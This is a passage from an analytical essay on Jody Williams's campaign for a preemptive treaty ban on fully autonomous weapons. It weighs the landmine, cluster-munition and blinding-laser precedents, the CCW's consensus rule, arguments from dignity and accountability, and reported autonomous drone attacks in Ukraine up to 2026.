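# Jody Williams's case for banning autonomous weapons by treaty before they are used

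## What Williams took from the landmine treaty to autonomous weapons

Jody Williams is an American peace campaigner who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that she coordinated from the start. According to *Jody Williams*, a short biography from the Nobel Women's Initiative, the group of women laureates that she chairs, she was the coalition's sole staff member, and it grew from two organisations to more than 1,300. In 2011 she began to argue for a treaty like the landmine ban that would prohibit weapons that can choose and kill human targets on their own, before any army fielded them. She was still opposed to them a decade later, when Common Dreams (2021) reported her view that nobody needs such weapons.

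States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. They had discussed landmines under the same treaty in the 1990s, and the outcome shaped much of what Williams later asked for.

### The person who decides to fire

Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, and campaigners call it a killer robot. Definitions vary little between parties. *Autonomous weapons* (2016), a statement that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) read at the Geneva talks, describes systems that select and attack targets "without human intervention". The machine need not be clever or have a will of its own. When the Campaign to Stop Killer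 Robots (2013) launched, the roboticist Noel Sharkey said that it meant computer-directed weapons, not the self-willed robots of the *Terminator* films.

Williams remarked in *Killer Robots*, a November 2012 broadcast interview on Democracy Now!, that most people who hear the phrase "killer robot" think of drones. She put a good deal of effort into distinguishing the two. She did so most plainly in *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'* (Mitra, 2016), an interview for the Indian news site Firstpost. A drone may fly its whole route by itself, she said, but a person still watches a screen and decides "to push the button". Without that person, the drone becomes a fully autonomous weapon. Her test therefore depends only on whether a person makes the decision to fire, however much of the flying, searching or tracking the machine does.

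Williams's test settles the ordinary cases but leaves some difficult ones. Missile defences already fire without waiting for a person, because nobody could react in time to a barrage. Williams told Mitra that some governments denied the existence of autonomous weapons to keep these systems out of any treaty. She did not say that a ban should cover them ("One could argue about that too"), and when Mitra asked whether defensive use could be legitimate, she said it would depend. South Korea's border sentry guns, which Williams described as a flick of a switch away from autonomy, are an even harder case. Steve Goose, then head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch and Williams's husband, said in the Democracy Now! interview that a person could still override one such system but was unlikely to in practice. Being able to veto a machine's choice is different from making the choice, and Williams's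 test leaves unclear how much of a human role is enough.

Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the standard that a person must make the decision to use force against a target and be able to answer for it. Its exact content is still disputed. Williams accepted the principle and used it to define what states should ban.

### Ban, regulate, divide or declare

A preemptive ban would prohibit states from developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons before anyone puts them into service. The campaign demanded this ban in 2013, through national laws as well as a treaty. The ban would cover only weapons that fire without a human decision, so it would not prohibit armed drones as a class.

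Regulation would permit autonomous weapons but limit how, where or against whom a force may use them. It is based on international humanitarian law, the laws of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires each state to check the legality of any new weapon, a procedure called Article 36 review. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), a statement in Geneva, started from the position that any use of autonomous weapons, like that of any other weapon, would have to comply with applicable law.

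A two-tier treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which shifts the dispute to which weapons belong in each tier. The least demanding option is a code of conduct or political declaration, in which states announce how they intend to behave. It is not legally binding, so a government could depart from it without breaking the law.

### How the landmine ban left Geneva

Landmines were first regulated when one of the CCW's early protocols set limits on their use. Williams gave her account of why it failed in a speech in Oslo in December 1997, published by RFK Human Rights as *Protection from landmines and non-violence*. The protocol set out when commanders could lay mines, but left them to judge, in the middle of a battle, whether the rules applied. She said that soldiers trying to save their own lives use whatever they have. She also objected that a mine cannot tell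 a soldier from a woman collecting firewood and keeps working after the war has ended, problems that better drafting could not solve. The ICBL's *Why the Ban* treats this as the decisive reason for prohibition, because neither technical changes nor new rules on use could make mines discriminate.

Six organisations, among them Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, issued a joint call for a ban in October 1992. They first sought it within the CCW, by amending the landmine protocol, but that attempt ended on 3 May 1996, when a conference to review the treaty closed without a prohibition. Williams told Mitra that the states had left the convention weaker than before. Maslen and Herby, who worked for the ICRC and were part of its delegation at the later treaty talks, are less severe in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998). They record that many of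 the changes were widely welcomed, though the result fell far short of the ban that more than 40 states already supported. In both accounts, a sizeable group of governments wanted a ban and could not get one in that forum, which is what matters for her later argument.

Canada then invited the willing governments to Ottawa. About 50 took part in October 1996, expecting to plan a strategy. At the closing session, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return within about a year and sign a finished treaty. Campaigners cheered while the delegates sat in silence. Williams recalled in her Oslo speech that even the friendly delegates were horrified, but they could hardly refuse because they had just signed a declaration in favour of a ban. Austria supplied a draft, and meetings followed in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final negotiation in Oslo in September 1997.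 This series of meetings, run by volunteer states outside the CCW, is called the Ottawa process.

The difference between the Oslo and Geneva talks was the voting. In the CCW, states decide by consensus, and in practice any one member can block a decision. The Oslo rules, as Maslen and Herby describe them, called for a two-thirds majority wherever consensus proved impossible. Only states that had formally backed the Brussels declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban could vote, and all others attended as observers. The declaration had 97 signatories. To block the treaty, opponents would have needed more than a third of the votes, all held by governments that had already committed themselves to a ban.

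The conference refused three exceptions that, under consensus, a determined state could have made a condition of its agreement. The United States wanted one to suit its position in Korea and another for anti-personnel mines built into mixed weapons systems. A different government wanted to keep the right to use mines in "exceptional circumstances". Williams said in her Oslo speech in December 1997 that rule by consensus would "inevitably" have produced a gutted treaty, whereas the text had come out stronger than the draft. She repeated the point in almost the same words in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999). The conference formally adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official history, *Adoption of the Convention*. In December 121 governments signed it, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

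Williams also complained that delegates to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons kept saying they could not proceed until they knew what they were discussing. She dismissed this as a ploy, saying that negotiators always settle the final definition of a weapon last. The landmine talks largely support her claim. Maslen and Herby report that the definition of an anti-personnel mine was among the most disputed points, that Austria rewrote it in March 1997 to remove the ambiguous word "primarily", and that governments were still debating it in Oslo that September. But those governments were arguing about borderline cases of a weapon that every army knew. More of the definition is open when nobody has fielded the weapon.

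### "Dictatorship by one"

By 2016 Williams had summed up the lesson, telling Mitra that consensus "really means dictatorship by one". She found it appalling that a single country could hold the rest of the world hostage. States in the CCW must agree to hold talks, then to turn the talks into a negotiation, then to adopt a text, and a single objector can block any of these steps.

The veto kept the CCW first from starting negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and later from agreeing on a protocol. Israel used the weapons heavily in Lebanon in 2006, and perhaps a million of the small bombs failed to explode. Afterward, 30 states proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol, but that November it failed to adopt even a mandate to begin, according to a timeline in nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Cluster munitions*. The Arms Control Association's *107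 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* names Russia and the United States among the countries that had refused to speed up the work. Norway then pursued a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada had done with landmines, and worked with many of the same campaigners. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *History*, states adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008 and opened it for signature in Oslo that December. The CCW did eventually negotiate a milder protocol of its own but failed to agree on it in November 2008, as Crimes of War (2008) reported. It failed again three years later, according to Human Rights Watch (2011).

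So Williams had two cases in which the CCW stalled and a self-selected group of states agreed a treaty less than two years after its first initiative. Crimes of War noted that the United States, Russia and China, together with others holding most of the world's cluster munitions, stayed out of the 2008 treaty, and the same three powers had not signed the landmine ban. Williams's answer, in Smith and Brilliant's podcast *Jody Williams*, recorded in 2014, was that the landmine had become so disreputable that even these countries largely obeyed the treaty. The CCW's reliance on consensus makes a ban difficult but has not always made one impossible, since in 1995 its members agreed a protocol that preemptively banned blinding laser weapons.

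### From drones to a campaign

Williams came to autonomous weapons through an article mainly about American drone strikes, especially those of the CIA in Pakistan. In *Borderless Battlefield*, published that spring in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*, Williams (2011) criticized how the United States used drones: target lists were secret, civilian operators had no right to take part in hostilities, and nobody counted the bystanders killed. To address these problems, she wanted the government to publish casualty figures, obey existing law and submit to public debate, but she did not ask for a ban on drones.

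Near the end, Williams turned to machines with no "man in the loop" and changed her remedy to an outright ban. She had quoted Edward Barrett, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, who thought the moral risks of unmanned systems called for better informing and monitoring the officials in charge. She replied that this "does not go far enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which states should ban before they reached the world market and set off an arms race. She argued this point only briefly, asking what law would control such a robot and whether a tribunal could try it, and doubting that anyone could fully anticipate its behaviour.

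In the 2012 interview, Goose said the main problem with drones was how the Obama administration had used them, whereas with killer robots it was "the nature of the weapon". This repeats the landmine argument that rules can in principle correct how a weapon is used, but not a fault in the weapon itself. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a pressure fuse will never be able to recognise a civilian, while it is disputed whether a computer someday could.

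The campaign began in a kitchen. Williams told Smith that her research for the article had frightened her more than nuclear weapons did, and that she had persuaded Goose to help gather organisations they knew from earlier campaigns. Representatives of seven groups met in New York on 19 October 2012 and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013 with nine organisations on its steering committee, several of which had worked on the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns.

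In 1992, the landmine coalition called for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of a weapon that armies already held by the million. The campaign against autonomous weapons sought a ban on development, production and use. There were no stockpiles to destroy, and the treaty would have to cover research.

The new campaign also lacked the kind of evidence that the landmine campaign had relied on. Williams (1997), in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, her address at the treaty signing, traced the earlier movement to people who cleared mines and fitted artificial limbs. Fully autonomous weapons had no victims whom campaigners could bring to a conference. When Smith suggested that she had gone from a weapon of the past to one of the future, she agreed, and added that landmines had never been worth much money, whereas the new weapons were worth billions of dollars to researchers and defence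 companies.

Even so, the early diplomacy moved quickly. Seven months after the launch, the CCW's members agreed to hold informal talks. On 12 May 2014, the day before the talks opened, 14 people and six organisations that had won the Nobel Peace Prize endorsed a preemptive ban. Their statement, in the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on "Killer Robots"* (2014), repeats Williams's distinction between drones, which still need people at screens to fire, and the weapons to be banned, which would fire without human involvement. The signatories, who included Desmond Tutu and F. W. de Klerk, feared that such machines would make going to war easier, shift its burden onto civilians and leave nobody accountable for unlawful killings. Williams delivered the statement to the meeting herself, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call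 for killer robots ban* (2014).

Despite her contempt for consensus, Williams and her allies first sought a ban through the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2015) wanted it to be a sixth protocol, with formal negotiations starting after a review conference in late 2016 and finishing within one or two years. In *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate*, Williams (2015) asked the CCW for a formal mandate aimed at prohibition and warned that more "unfocussed" informal talks would produce nothing. By April 2016, after a third round of informal talks, she was openly discussing a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. She told Mitra that a treaty is only a contract, and that with a big enough house she could invite the countries of the world to negotiate one in her living room.

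## Why she wanted the ban before the weapons were used

Williams wanted the ban early because she expected that once one army fielded fully autonomous weapons, every other army would want them. In an October 2015 statement for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, she wrote that no military had yet fielded such a weapon, so the claim that armies needed it was "specious at best". If the weapons did reach the battlefield, the result would be "the creation of military necessity where none yet exists". By "military necessity" she meant the conviction that an army cannot do without a weapon. Lawyers use the term more strictly, for measures that a force needs to defeat its enemy and that no rule of war forbids.

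### How one army's weapon becomes every army's need

While nobody has autonomous weapons, nobody is at a disadvantage for lacking them. Once one army fields them, its rivals have to expect machines that react faster than their own soldiers, and the obvious response is to acquire the same machines. Each government can then truthfully say that it needs them, but that need exists only because the others have them, and a treaty agreed beforehand would have prevented it.

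Williams had met this reasoning while researching her 2011 article on drones, in which she quoted a defence contractor who held that the US military had "little choice" but to pursue robots. The contractor argued that robots might spare soldiers' lives, that the first country to have them would gain enormous advantages, and that letting another power get them first would be unacceptable. Any other government could give the same reason for trying to get them before the United States.

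Williams thought that money then keeps the weapon in service, as it had with the drone. The United States rushed the Predator to Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s while it was still in basic testing, and hastily armed it after September 2001. Between the fiscal years 2006 and 2010, the Pentagon's annual budget for developing and buying drones rose from $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion, and its stock grew from fewer than 3,000 to more than 6,500. By then, manufacturers were pressing Congress to loosen an agreement among at least 34 countries on exporting unmanned delivery systems, so that they could sell more abroad. Williams worried about companies promoting "weapons we never knew we needed in the first place". In *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, a VICE essay for a general audience, she wrote more bluntly that contractors used the billions they received to push for more, and that the real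 "need" was continued military dominance.

She mostly left readers to infer the last step, that a ban then becomes far harder. This is plausible, since a government would have to scrap weapons it had paid for and trust its rivals to do the same. But her own career is a reason not to treat it as a rule. Armies had used landmines and cluster munitions for decades before states banned them, and the people they had maimed were the campaigns' best evidence. She would probably reply that far more money is at stake in autonomous weapons than there ever was in landmines.

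Her starting point is weaker than she made it sound. An army may need a weapon that nobody has yet managed to build, so the absence of a weapon from every army does not prove that none needs it. Missile defences, which she discussed with Mitra, need a machine's speed because of the incoming missiles, whether or not a rival has automated its own defences. The argument from created necessity works best for weapons that an army wants mainly because an opponent has them.

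### Wider ownership, easier wars and the police

Williams expected the weapons to spread beyond the countries that built them. In 2011 she counted well over forty countries, besides the United States and Israel, that were researching, making or buying drones of some kind. Five years later she told Mitra that 40 nations had lethal drones and that autonomous weapons would proliferate too. The two figures measure different things, so they don't give a rate of growth, but they show the spread of drones from which she was extrapolating.

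She also thought that governments would go to war more readily if no dead soldiers came home to upset the public. In *PART II*, a later essay in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, she added a second argument, about the conscience of operators. Drone pilots leave the job in large numbers, she wrote, and some of them speak out. In one interview with four former pilots, one called an operation he had taken part in "cowardly murder". Autonomous aircraft would not quit or speak out. Only this second argument is specific to autonomy. Remotely piloted drones already keep their own side's crews out of danger, and Edward Barrett, the naval ethicist she had quoted in 2011, was writing about unmanned systems in general when he warned that making war easier to wage could lead to more unjust wars.

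In 2015, Williams extended her argument to police forces. North Dakota had just allowed its police to arm drones with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets, and in the VICE essay she took this as a sign that battlefield robots would end up with the police too. Her Georgetown essay added border guards and authoritarian governments putting down protests. The North Dakota law concerned drones, so it is not evidence that police want machines that fire on their own. But her concern about policing helps explain why she wanted to prohibit development and production as well as use. The laws of war do not govern ordinary policing, so a rule about conduct in battle would leave the police free to buy whatever the arms industry had already built.

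### Two swarms with secret programs

Her most developed example is a battle between two swarms of autonomous jets. She gave Mitra a short version in 2016, with the United States and Russia as the opponents, and a fuller one in the Georgetown essay. A commander attacks with a swarm of autonomous fighters that carry autonomous missiles, and the opposing commander responds in kind. Each side has written its own software and keeps it secret. Each swarm responds to what its sensors register, including the movements of the other swarm, which is responding to it in the same way. Each side can rehearse against copies of its own aircraft or guesses about the enemy's, but never against the enemy's actual software, so neither can predict how the battle will go.

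Williams told Mitra that a hacker who broke into the program controlling a swarm could redirect the whole swarm, whereas a mutinous pilot can divert only one aircraft. An enemy could also feed false signals to the machines' sensors. In her account, such a battle could then escalate, "perhaps even leading to the use of nuclear weapons".

Speed sets the swarms apart from human commanders, who also surprise one another and fight without knowing the enemy's orders. Williams quoted Jack Shanahan, an American general who said in 2019 that parts of a future fight would play out in microseconds. In an ordinary crisis people can hold their fire while they find out what happened, but an exchange at that pace would be over before anyone understood it. Escalation to nuclear weapons is more speculative. As long as people control the launch, somebody still has to decide to answer a lost air battle with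 a nuclear strike, although confusion about the enemy's intentions would make that decision more dangerous.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban, lists hacking and accidental escalation as practical objections to the weapons in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published by *Issues in Science and Technology*. He adds that military planners already take these objections seriously. This supports Williams's view of the danger, but it also means armies have their own reasons to guard against it without a treaty.

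### Whether the weapons were inevitable

Williams also rejected the claim that the weapons were inevitable. In *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, written during the April talks in Geneva, Williams (2015) compared the word to a mallet that people used to make opposition feel pointless. In October she added that the weapons would be inevitable only if those who thought them wrong did nothing. The mallet comparison addresses why people make the prediction. To show that the prediction could be false, she used the ban on blinding lasers, weapons designed to destroy a person's eyesight permanently.

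The CCW's members adopted the ban on blinding lasers on 13 October 1995, before anyone had used the weapon in war. This history supports Williams's case more than her brief mention of it suggests. Sweden had proposed a ban on anti-personnel lasers twice in 1988 and failed both times, according to a legal text in the ICRC's casebook. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum to the Geneva delegates, reports that the United States had already invested in the technology, and that the ICRC warned the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and were about to be mass-produced and exported. It adds that experts convened by the ICRC argued that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, which helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Williams makes the same argument about proliferation.

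Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, accepted that no signatory had broken the ban on blinding lasers and that no state had used them in combat, but she thought the ban was a poor model for one on autonomous weapons. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she drew on two historical studies to list twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. These include that the weapon is ineffective, that other means can do the same task, that the ban is clear and narrow, and that other states can detect violations. She found that only one of the twelve, pressure from campaigners, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

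The difference is mostly in what states had to give up. The laser protocol covers only weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their lasers for aiming and measuring distance, and they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily, which often served the same purpose. Shortly before the ban, the Pentagon announced that it opposed blinding as a method of warfare, and Human Rights Watch observed at the time that the new policy seemed worded to let every existing American laser programme continue. Autonomy, by contrast, can be added to almost any weapon, and Crootof considered it uniquely effective where a person could not survive or could not react in time. It is also hard to see from outside, because an aircraft's software determines whether it waits for a person's approval.

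Human Rights Watch acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have been a "groundbreaking addition" to warfare and that autonomous weapons might transform it, and concluded that this made a ban more urgent. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Lessons from CCW Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* similarly holds that the harm remains however useful the weapon is. Both replies address whether a ban is desirable, but Crootof was asking whether states would agree to one, and they have more reason to refuse if the weapon might transform war. Rosert and Sauer's *How not to stop the killer robots*, which compares autonomous weapons with both lasers and landmines, makes the related criticism that the campaign copied its earlier successes instead of fitting its strategy to the new problem.

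The laser ban therefore shows that a weapon under development does not always reach the battlefield. But it is weak evidence that powerful states will renounce weapons they expect to win wars with. Russell's comparison with biological weapons is more useful on that question. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons, once perfected, would give anyone a cheap way to kill on a mass scale. In 1969 President Nixon renounced them because he had come to believe they would make the United States less secure. Russell made the same appeal to self-interest in Geneva in 2015, and he recalls that the American and British delegations were not pleased.

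### What armies had used by November 2026

The campaign had less time than it first believed. Russell remembers Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel laureates saying that the weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". As late as 2017, Russia's ambassador told him angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

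Autonomous weapons may have first been used in Libya in 2020. A UN panel reported the following year that Turkish-made drones there "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. This describes what the drones could do, and Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) pointed out that the report left it unclear whether they had killed anyone in that mode.

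In most of the fighting since then, software has helped find or follow a target while a person controlled the strike. Williams's ban would not cover this. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), broadcast on 16 November as the CCW's review conference opened, described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Two reports from the preceding summer describe something different.

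One reported attack was a Ukrainian test in about mid-2024, which became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, names Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, as the source. People chose the area, and software was to find and attack any target inside it. Nobody watched the killings, and the company inferred what had happened from the bodies that piloted drones found afterwards. This is as close to Williams's definition as any reported attack, but the account depends on the word of a manufacturer with a product to sell. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still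 described it as unconfirmed in August.

The other is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, for which there is physical evidence. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that it selected its own target on the last stretch, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building, exploded and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and others and found small Nvidia computers, code listing the kinds of object to attack, and no antennas for remote control. The specialists are from one side in the war, though Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computers.

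Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. The details don't fully support that claim, because people chose the petrol station before the software chose a propane tank there. The drone missed the tank and killed three people the software had not chosen. The drone counts as a fully autonomous weapon if "target" in the definition means the tank, but arguably not if it means the petrol station.

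Williams's forecast was partly right, since armies at war now justify these weapons as necessary. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents Ukraine's adoption of the technology as a way to counter Russia and sets survival against ethics. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether. But the need arose somewhat differently from how Williams described it. The Ukrainian test was secret for two years, so the Russian drones were probably not a response to it. Both armies more likely turned to autonomy because they already faced jamming, which cuts the radio link that a piloted drone needs and an autonomous one can do without. The first use also did not immediately make the weapon indispensable. Ukraine ran the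 test once, and a Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that people still made the key decisions in his pilots' systems.

Williams told Mitra in 2016 that the countries developing autonomous weapons had no interest in prohibiting them. Ten years later NPR listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and described them as already developing and using semi-autonomous weapons. The prospect of an advantage was enough to make these countries resist a ban, so it was already difficult to achieve in the years when she thought it would be easiest.

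The evidence is stronger that she was right about proliferation. After the failed talks of 2021, Russell wrote that more than a dozen countries were developing highly capable autonomous weapons. The drones in Libya had come from a Turkish manufacturer despite a UN arms embargo. Nvidia does not sell its computer in Russia, but the computer costs a few hundred dollars and is easy to buy from resellers, so a smaller state or an armed group could get one the same way. In November 2026, human rights groups quoted by NPR still described terrorist use as a future danger.

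### Which weapons a treaty could still forestall

Some critics thought from the start that it was too late for a preemptive ban. Crootof (2015) argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that autonomous weapons already existed. She counted as autonomous any system that could select and attack targets independently, including missile defences that armies had fielded long before. Russell classes these defences as autonomous but not lethal, because they shoot at missiles. The campaign never based its case on them, and a ban on them would not have been preemptive even in 2013.

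Drones that pick out an object at a place chosen by people are now in use, at least experimentally. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators have examined wreckage from several such attacks. A ban on these drones would have to stop a practice that has already begun, as the landmine ban did on a far larger scale. It is less clear whether weapons released to attack anyone they find in an area have been used. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, a treaty can no longer come before their first use. It could still come before any army adopts them as ordinary equipment, which is when Williams expected budgets and rivalry to start driving decisions.

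A ban could still be fully preemptive for the weapons in Williams's swarm example, which have not appeared in a war. Neither has the weapon that worries Russell most, a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive and is cheap enough to release by the million. But a treaty limited to weapons like these would be much narrower than the one Williams asked for.

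## Why she thought rules, reviews and voluntary codes were not enough

Even a treaty that came too late to be preemptive would need a reason to prohibit fully autonomous weapons instead of regulating them. In her Georgetown essay, the second of a pair, written in 2019 or later, Williams argued most fully that killing by machine violates the right to life and human dignity, because machines are not moral beings and have no empathy or compassion. She had said more briefly in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' 2013 launch statement that letting machines make life-or-death decisions in battle "crosses a fundamental moral line".

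If Williams is right that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, no rule about use can remove that wrong. A rule can confine a weapon to a small area or to enemy soldiers, and engineers can make it more accurate, but the machine still makes the decision. In her view, even a robot that never hit a civilian would wrong the soldiers it killed.

Williams asserted that killing people with robots violates their dignity more than she argued for it. Like a robot, an artillery crew shelling a map square does not consider each person there, and she did not explain why killing them with a shell respects their dignity when killing them with a robot does not. Judging by her test for autonomy, the difference may be that somebody decided to fire the shell and could have decided not to. Readers who find that difference trivial will find little else in her texts to persuade them.

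Her allies tried to give the moral objection a legal basis. In an April 2018 statement to the CCW, Human Rights Watch (2018) said that the ethical concerns "trump all" and invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of international humanitarian law that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It argued that states should not develop weapons that violate either. Wareham (2020), in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of its 2019 meeting in Berlin, provides some evidence about public conscience, citing an Ipsos survey in 26 countries in which 61 percent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. However, the campaign had commissioned the poll, and 61 percent is well short of universal opposition.

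### Compassion and the laws of war

Williams often combined the arguments from dignity and compassion, but they are different. In a 2012 interview on Democracy Now!, she said that soldiers often weigh other circumstances before deciding whether to kill, and that a robot was very unlikely to do so. Her compassion argument is about results, because it claims that some people in the line of fire will be spared if humans are in charge. Tom Standage of *The Economist* made the opposite claim on the same programme. He said that armies could program robots not to rape or burn down villages, and that robots would not act out of anger or excitement. Williams replied about mercy but did not address his point about anger.

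In her 2011 article, Williams cited Dave Grossman, a retired American officer who has written about killing in war, for the view that physical and emotional distance from the victim makes killing easier. She thought that someone firing from thousands of miles away was about as disconnected from the battlefield as a person could get. If so, drone crews have already lost some of the restraint she wanted to preserve, and replacing them with software would remove less of it than replacing infantry would.

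She also doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. Her Georgetown essay relies on the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate to the military advantage. She wrote that unexpected changes in a battle would be hard for a machine to handle. In 2016, with Mitra, she went further, saying that such weapons "cannot possibly comply" with the laws of war.

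Better technology could prove that prediction wrong. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had said in 2012 that a machine could not tell a girl pointing an ice cream from a person pointing a rifle. Telling the two apart is a problem of image recognition, which engineers were already working on for other purposes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) what would happen to a ban based on current technology if the technology improved, and pointed to the sensors in self-driving cars. Stuart Russell supports a ban, yet he wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that he had come to see the focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake".

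Judging proportionality is harder to automate than recognising a target. The military value of destroying a bridge depends on the rest of the campaign, and no camera can show how many civilian deaths that value would justify. A commander could make the judgement before launch if the weapon were limited to a small enough area and a short enough time, but this argument becomes less convincing the longer the weapon searches on its own.

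People also make these judgements badly, as Williams had documented. In her 2011 article she called the American pursuit of Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, one of the most egregious failures of proportionality and discrimination. The strike that killed him in August 2009 also killed twelve others, including his wife and mother. The whole pursuit, including some sixteen earlier attempts, killed between 207 and 321 additional people, depending on the news accounts. Human operators fired in every case. A fair comparison would therefore be between the machine and the people who actually conduct such strikes, but Williams usually compared it with a conscientious soldier.

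Williams argued in the Georgetown essay that the software would be written by biased people, not by a neutral "superior intellect", and that facial recognition already had problems of this kind. The same difficulty arises here, because if everyone is biased, so is the soldier whom the machine replaces. Software adds another danger, since an army can copy one faulty program into thousands of weapons, whereas soldiers' prejudices vary. But testing can find some of these faults before deployment, so bias is a stronger argument for strict testing than for prohibition.

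### Who would stand trial

In Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Williams, speaking at a peace conference in The Hague in 2015, asked the audience to imagine a drone that takes off, decides by itself that the room they are in is a target and blows it up. She asked whether the programmer was accountable, or Lockheed Martin, which built it, and said, "You certainly can't bring the drone to trial." In her Georgetown essay, she added the commander who launched the weapon to the list of those possibly accountable and concluded that victims would struggle to get justice.

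Each of these people has a plausible defence. The programmer wrote the code long before the attack and did not choose that room as a target. The manufacturer supplied what a government had ordered. The commander sent out the drone but did not pick the target and may have been unable to foresee the choice. The campaign added in its 2013 launch statement that people have little incentive to prevent harm if nobody has to answer for it.

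When the interviewer in The Hague asked who would control a swarm, Williams named the commander who decided to release it. A legislature could close part of the accountability gap by making that commander, or the state, liable for whatever followed. This would compensate the victims and restore the incentive to be careful. Criminal guilt is harder to assign, because a court would have to convict someone of an attack he neither ordered nor expected. Because this remaining problem comes from removing the human decision, accountability gives Williams a stronger case than bias does. But a state willing to accept compensation without convictions could still prefer regulation to a ban.

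A human decision also does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for it. In 2011 Williams complained that the CIA could choose people to kill based on their "pattern of life", meaning their observed behaviour, without knowing their names. She could find no indication of who was accountable for the bystanders killed.

### Monitoring and legal review

Williams wanted more openness about drones but did not think it would be enough for fully autonomous weapons. In 2011 she rejected Edward Barrett's proposal to inform and monitor officials better. She gave no detailed reason, but one follows from her definition of fully autonomous weapons. Monitoring changes what people do. For example, an official who learns that a strike killed the wrong family can choose differently next time. With such a weapon, the official decides whether to send it, but no person decides whom it kills.

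Five years later she was more scornful. She told Mitra that governments' talk of transparency and Article 36 reviews made her "want to scream". In such a review, a state assesses its own weapon and need not share the results. Williams objected that no country would reveal its programs to the others. Outsiders would then have to take the review on trust, and even the state's own lawyers could not know how its weapon would behave in a battle like the one between her two swarms.

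She also had reasons to distrust the reviewers. In 2011 she wrote that the companies building robotic weapons gave "lip service—if even that" to the laws of war, and she cited law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell's view that the armed services knew less and less about those laws. Legal checks are also easy to skimp when an army buys weapons quickly and informally. She quoted a report on a 2008 meeting of officers and researchers at Harvard, which described new firms, unconstrained by the Pentagon's formal buying procedures, getting systems to the troops "with astonishing speed".

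Her objection to reviews is weaker for simpler weapons. If a weapon attacks one kind of radar in an empty desert, a reviewer can learn most of what matters from trials. Armies keep the designs of most weapons secret, and Article 36 has never required disclosure. Secrecy would also make a ban hard to enforce. Her case is stronger for weapons whose behaviour depends on an opponent's unknown program, because even an honest reviewer with full access to his own side's code could not predict what they would do.

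### "Premature" and undefined

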